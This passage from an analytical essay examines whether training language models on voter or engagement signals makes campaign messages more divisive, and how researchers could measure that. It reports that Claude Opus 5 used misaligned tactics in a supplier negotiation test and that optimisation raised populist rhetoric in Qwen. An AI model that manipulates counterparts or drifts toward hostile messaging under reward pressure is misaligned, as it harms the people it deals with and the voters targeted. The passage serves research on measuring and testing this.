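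The regulation restricts the private channels that strategic extremism depends on, though it doesn't prohibit hostile messages. It also provides for a public archive of online political adverts, where journalists and rivals can find them. In the formula by Glaeser and colleagues, a party whose message is seen by 60% of its followers and 10% of others moves 71% of the distance to its followers' average view. If publicity raises the share of others who see the message to 40%, the party moves only 20% of that distance. Archiving an advert doesn't mean that voters see it, so the archive's real effect would probably be smaller.

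Newsletters to a party's own members and subscribers are exempt, provided the party doesn't use personal data to decide who gets which message. So a party could still train a model on its supporters' donations and send the most successful appeal to all of them.

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems whose manipulative or deceptive techniques distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to. This ban would be hard to apply to an openly partisan message that makes accurate claims. The Act also classes systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk. Their providers must assess risks to fundamental rights, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

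The high-risk category excludes tools whose output voters never encounter directly, such as campaign logistics software. It is less clear how the category applies to a model that recommends drafts to staff, who then decide what to send. Releasing a high-risk system as open source does not exempt it.

American law gives voters less protection from deception than it gives shoppers. Federal consumer law prohibits deceptive sales practices, and El and Zou based their check for misleading adverts on it. No equivalent federal rule covers campaign statements in general, partly because the Constitution strongly protects political speech. An American campaign that trains an open-weight model on its supporters' responses would therefore face few legal limits on how hostile the messages become.

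## How to measure whether a system is becoming more divisive

A company that bans divisive messages, or a developer who penalizes them, needs a reliable way to count them. Most existing checks instead count something related to divisiveness, such as populist phrases or rudeness, and researchers have compared some of them with human judgment on only 20 or 30 examples. Even a good check needs thousands of messages to detect a small change, and it can't show whether the messages make anyone more hostile.

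### Checks on the message

El and Zou's probe for populist rhetoric checks for charged phrases, such as "fight for the people", whether or not they attack a group. It would probably flag "I will fight for the people of this valley until the ferry runs again", though that sentence attacks nobody. It could miss a statement that calls immigrants a danger to children without using slogans.

In El and Zou's check on 20 statements, the probe caught all ten populist ones. But its two false alarms, mentioned earlier, came from only ten other statements, so the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. This affects the main result, because

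true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

Suppose the probe catches every populist statement but also wrongly flags 20% of the others. Qwen's measured rise from 26.7% to 30.0% would then reflect a true rise from about 8% to 12.5%, a relative increase of about half instead of an eighth. But if training changed the model's style enough that the probe wrongly flagged 24% of non-populist statements afterward, the true rate would not have risen.

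Checking arguments against a list of persuasion tactics gives more detail. Wei and colleagues gave their judge model the definition of one tactic at a time, usually with an example from an unrelated topic, and asked whether the prosecutor's argument used it. Much of the 95% agreement with human readers mentioned earlier would be expected by chance, because most arguments don't use most of the forbidden tactics, so two raters would both usually answer "no". Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the six most common forbidden tactics it was 0.78.

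The readers did not review the 31 acceptable tactics, which include appeals to loyalty. "We have always looked after our own on this street, and those families will never be our own" could count as an acceptable loyalty appeal.

Other recent tests of manipulation also focus on dishonesty and pressure. Wei and colleagues cite MASK, which compares a model's statements with the beliefs it expresses when asked separately, and DeceptionBench, which varies the incentives and pressure on a model. They also cite a July 2026 test by Andon Labs in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 used misaligned tactics while negotiating with suppliers. A model could do well on tests of honesty and still describe a group with contempt, as long as the description was accurate.

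Toxicity tools such as Perspective estimate how likely readers are to find a text toxic, so how well they agree with people depends on whose ratings the developers trained them on. They are practical to run on millions of posts, but they can miss divisive text and flag harmless text. For example, they would probably give the polite leaflet about dangerous newcomers a low score and the complaint about the "bloody disgrace" of a bus timetable a higher one.

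*Measuring Social Media Polarization Using Large Language Models and Heuristic Rules* (Chowdhury, Rashid and Terejanu, 2026) scores exchanges between people. A language model labels whether a post and its reply take the same side, whether they agree, and whether either expresses strong dislike of people on the other side. Fixed rules turn these labels into a polarization score from 0 to 10. Calm agreement between allies, such as two people who agree that climate change is real, scores 6, so it counts as more polarized than polite disagreement between opponents, which scores 4. The paper does not report how well the labels or scores match human judgment.

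### The eight-part measure used on X

The measure behind the reranking experiment on X began as a survey. Political scientists had used it to test 25 ways of improving democratic attitudes among 32,059 Americans. It covers

- dislike of the other party's supporters
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to bipartisan cooperation
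- distrust of people in general
- unwillingness to mix with the other party's supporters
- rejection of facts that favour the other party.

In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) turned these attitudes into rules for rating posts. Two of them rated 405 political Facebook posts from 1 to 3 on how much each would promote each of the eight attitudes, giving every post a total between 8 and 24.

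The rules measure these attitudes crudely. For dislike of the other party's supporters, a post starts at 1 and gains a point for partisan name-calling and another for emotion or exaggeration. "I am thrilled beyond words that we saved the library!" would get 2, the same as an unemotional post containing a partisan insult. Name-calling or emotion also raises the rating for undemocratic practices to 2, even if the post supports none, so one angry insult can raise several of the eight scores.

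The two raters agreed closely on the totals, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.895 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They agreed less on support for violence, at 0.697. On 200 posts set aside for testing, GPT-4's totals correlated with the human totals at 0.75.

GPT-4's accuracy varied greatly between the parts. Its alpha was 0.81 for dislike of the other party's supporters. For undemocratic practices it was −0.09, no better than chance, even though GPT-4 matched the human rating on 72.5% of posts. A high percentage of matching ratings can be misleading in this way when one rating is much more common than the others.

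Piccardi and colleagues simplified the measure for use on X by asking GPT-3.5 a yes-or-no question about each part. They relied on the earlier study for evidence of accuracy, but that study had used a three-point scale on Facebook posts. Jia and colleagues did get similar results when they tried GPT-3.5 with their own scale.

A post counts as hostile if it gets at least four yeses. Dislike of the other party's supporters, general distrust, social distance and rejection of facts tended to appear together, so a post could reach four without supporting anything undemocratic. A calm post that supported violence, undemocratic practices and undemocratic candidates, but expressed none of the other attitudes, would score only three. The measure is therefore better at finding partisan hostility than threats to democracy. It could also miss an attack on a religious minority, because most of its questions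 concern political parties.

### Whose judgment counts

Raters with similar views could agree perfectly and share the same bias, so high agreement doesn't show that they are impartial. Jia and colleagues' raters belonged to the research team and had written the rating rules. Wei and colleagues' readers were computer science PhD students.

Suppose left-wing raters flag 80% of attacks on the left but only 30% of equally hostile attacks on the right, and right-wing raters do the reverse. A panel that is 70% left-wing would flag 65% of attacks on the left and 45% of attacks on the right. A model writing for right-wing candidates would then look more divisive than one writing for left-wing candidates, even if the two models were equally hostile. A balanced panel would flag 55% of both kinds of attack.

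Even a balanced panel's overall rating can be ambiguous. If half the panel flags a message, everyone may have found it borderline, or one side may have found it outrageous and the other fair. Researchers should publish the rate for each side as well as the overall rate. They can also swap the names of the parties in a message and check whether the judge, human or machine, gives the same verdict.

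A single label can also cover both fair criticism and scapegoating. A check for anti-elite language might flag both "The water company dumped sewage in the river and its directors took bonuses" and "Foreigners own the water company, and foreigners don't care if your children are ill." The first blames an elite for something specific, while the second blames people for their nationality.

Asking raters several narrower questions would help. Does the message blame particular people for what they did, or a whole group? What evidence does it give? Does it express contempt, or present the group as a threat? Gerard and colleagues identified six parts of hostile rhetoric that could be a starting point, although even trained readers found them hard to label consistently.

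### Measuring the audience

The feeling thermometer can detect changes that other questions don't. Jia and colleagues had 1,380 American partisans either read 60 political posts in one of six feeds or see no feed. People whose feed ranked posts by engagement were about five degrees colder towards the other party than people whose feed put posts with high eight-part scores last, and eight degrees colder than people who saw no feed.

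The feeds did not detectably change support for undemocratic practices, such as closing polling stations in areas that vote for the other party. Average support was only 15.6 on a scale from 0 to 100, so it had little room to fall. Piccardi and colleagues also found no significant change in the seven other attitudes, even though hostile posts changed people's thermometer ratings. Feelings may change more easily than these attitudes, or the questions about the attitudes may be less sensitive.

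Support for political violence matters more than a change of a few degrees on a feeling thermometer, but it is hard to study because it is rare. One standard survey question is how justified violence would be if the other party won more races in the next election. If a message raised the share of people who support violence from 3% to 4%, an experiment would need about 5,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Careless answers can also inflate apparent support, by about one percentage point if 2% of people choose "yes" or "no" at random.

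Willingness to deal with the other side is closer to everyday life than ratings of how warmly people feel toward each party. Surveys ask how comfortable people would be having close friends from the other party, or whether they want politicians from both parties to work together. Researchers could also observe choices, such as whether people accept lower pay for a task to avoid a partner from the other party. If a message attacks landlords or a religious minority, the questions should be about that group, because warmth ratings of the parties could miss the effect entirely.

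Even the feeling thermometer needs large samples. Piccardi and colleagues used a 70-person pilot to plan an experiment on reducing hostile posts, aiming for a 95% chance of detecting a two-degree change. The experiment's margin of error implies that the chance was only about 50%. They would have needed roughly twice as many people to raise it to 80%.

### Asking the people under attack

Most of these surveys cover the people who receive a message, but a divisive message can do more harm to the group it attacks. Members of that group may become afraid, stop taking part in politics or come to dislike the candidate's supporters in return. The supporters may hardly change because they already disliked the group.

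Suppose 1,000 supporters receive a message, and screenshots of it reach 200 members of the group it attacks. The supporters become one degree colder towards the group, and the group's members become eight degrees colder towards the supporters. A survey of the supporters alone would show an effect of one degree, but the average effect across everyone who saw the message is 2.2 degrees.

Small groups need their own survey, because a representative survey of 2,000 people will include only about 40 members of a group that makes up 2% of the population. Thermometer ratings vary so much between people that the average rating from those 40 would have a margin of error of around seven degrees. Researchers could also ask members whether the message describes them fairly and whether it makes them less willing to vote or speak in public.

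### Testing for selection

Before training, researchers can estimate w, the win rate in the selection formula, by asking the intended audience to compare the model's divisive drafts with its other drafts.

If divisive drafts win 58% of the time, this test needs only about 300 comparisons for an 80% chance of showing that the rate is above one half. El and Zou's 1,024 pairs of training drafts for Qwen should have included about 400 in which only one draft used populist rhetoric, so their data would probably be enough to run the test for simulated voters.

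Wei and colleagues' adjusted correlation serves the same purpose when a reward has many possible values. They recalculated it 100 times, leaving out one case each time, to see how much it depended on any single case. Researchers studying campaigns could do the same by leaving out one candidate at a time.

Whether hostile posts attract more likes can depend on which posts they are compared with. Before the intervention on X, people liked 4.6% of the posts that the eight-part measure flagged, 5.23% of other political posts and 4.29% of non-political posts. A recommender choosing from all posts might therefore learn to favour hostile posts over non-political ones, while a campaign model that writes only about politics might learn to avoid hostility.

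A correlation can also reflect other features of the drafts, such as their length or how specific they are. To isolate the effect of hostility, researchers could write two versions of a message with the same facts. After "The port lost 200 jobs", one version would continue "We can bring them back", and the other "That is what those people do to towns like ours."

They should then save copies of the model (checkpoints) during training and have each one write messages for the same test candidates. Judges shouldn't know which checkpoint wrote each message. If divisive messages increase much more than the selection formula predicts from w, selection is probably not the only cause.

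### How many messages a test needs

The number of independent messages needed from each version of a model is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of flagged messages before and after training. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. For 26.7% and 30.0%, the formula gives about 2,900 messages per version.

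El and Zou had 1,024. If the two sets of statements were independent, a real difference of this size would reach statistical significance only about 39% of the time.

El and Zou ran the populism probe three times on each model's statements. The results for Qwen were 26.5%, 26.5% and 27.0% before training, and 31.4%, 29.5% and 29.2% after rejection fine-tuning. Because each run used the same statements, the small differences between runs show how consistently GPT-4o labels them, not how much the result would change with another 1,024 candidates. Changing the candidates would typically move each percentage by about 1.4 points.

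Comparing the two versions candidate by candidate is more efficient, because some biographies invite populist language whichever model is writing. The number of candidates needed is then roughly

n = 7.85 × s / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where s is the share of candidates whose statement is populist in one version but not in the other. If s is 15%, about 1,080 candidates are enough. If s is 40%, the test needs about 2,900 again and pairing saves nothing. El and Zou's models all wrote for the same test candidates, so they could do this analysis, but their published totals don't include s.

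A claim about the training method, rather than about one trained model, requires several training runs, because adding more candidates can't show whether a second run would have the same effect.

### A complete test

To test the competing explanations, researchers could start by training four copies of the same open-weight model, one each on votes, turnout, shares and changes of opinion about issues. They would train a fifth copy on randomly chosen drafts. All five would write for the same invented candidates, so that the test doesn't influence a real election.

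The audience would be real people, with equal numbers of supporters, opponents and undecided voters. They could return the next day, unpaid, to vote in a mock election, and turnout would be the share who did. Training on turnout would run twice, once with messages only supporters could see and once with public messages.

This is feasible for votes. If about 1,000 people each judged 20 pairs of drafts, they would provide as many votes as El and Zou's simulated panels did in training one model. The final test would need about 1,530 candidates to detect a change like Qwen's under any of the four signals, allowing for the four comparisons. That figure assumes 15% of labels changed.

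The researchers would also write control messages to check that their measures distinguish hostility from dishonesty. A truthful but hostile message might say, "Two of the last three treasurers convicted of fraud belonged to the Harbour Party. That is what those people are like." A false but friendly one might say, "Harbour Party members helped me build the clinic, and they deserve half the credit", even though the candidate had nothing to do with the clinic. A good measure of divisiveness should flag the hostile message and pass the friendly one.

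The audience would receive both controls and a truthful, friendly version. Members of the parties and groups under attack would also see the messages, and everyone would answer the survey questions again a month later.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Divisive messages appeal to most audiences | They become more common under all four signals, roughly as the win rates before training predict |
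| Strategic extremism | They increase with turnout training when only supporters see the messages, but much less when everyone does |
| Competition for the middle | They become rarer with training on votes from the mixed audience |
| Hostility attracts attention | They increase with training on shares, but not with training on votes or opinions |
| Facts change minds | With training on opinions, factual claims increase and divisive messages do not |
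| Divisiveness comes from lying | They increase only in messages with false claims, and the truthful but hostile control wins no extra support |
| Side effect of training | They increase just as much in the model trained on random drafts |

More than one of these could be true. Training on private turnout could make messages more divisive while training on votes made them less so. A campaign that used both signals could get either result, depending on how it weighted them.
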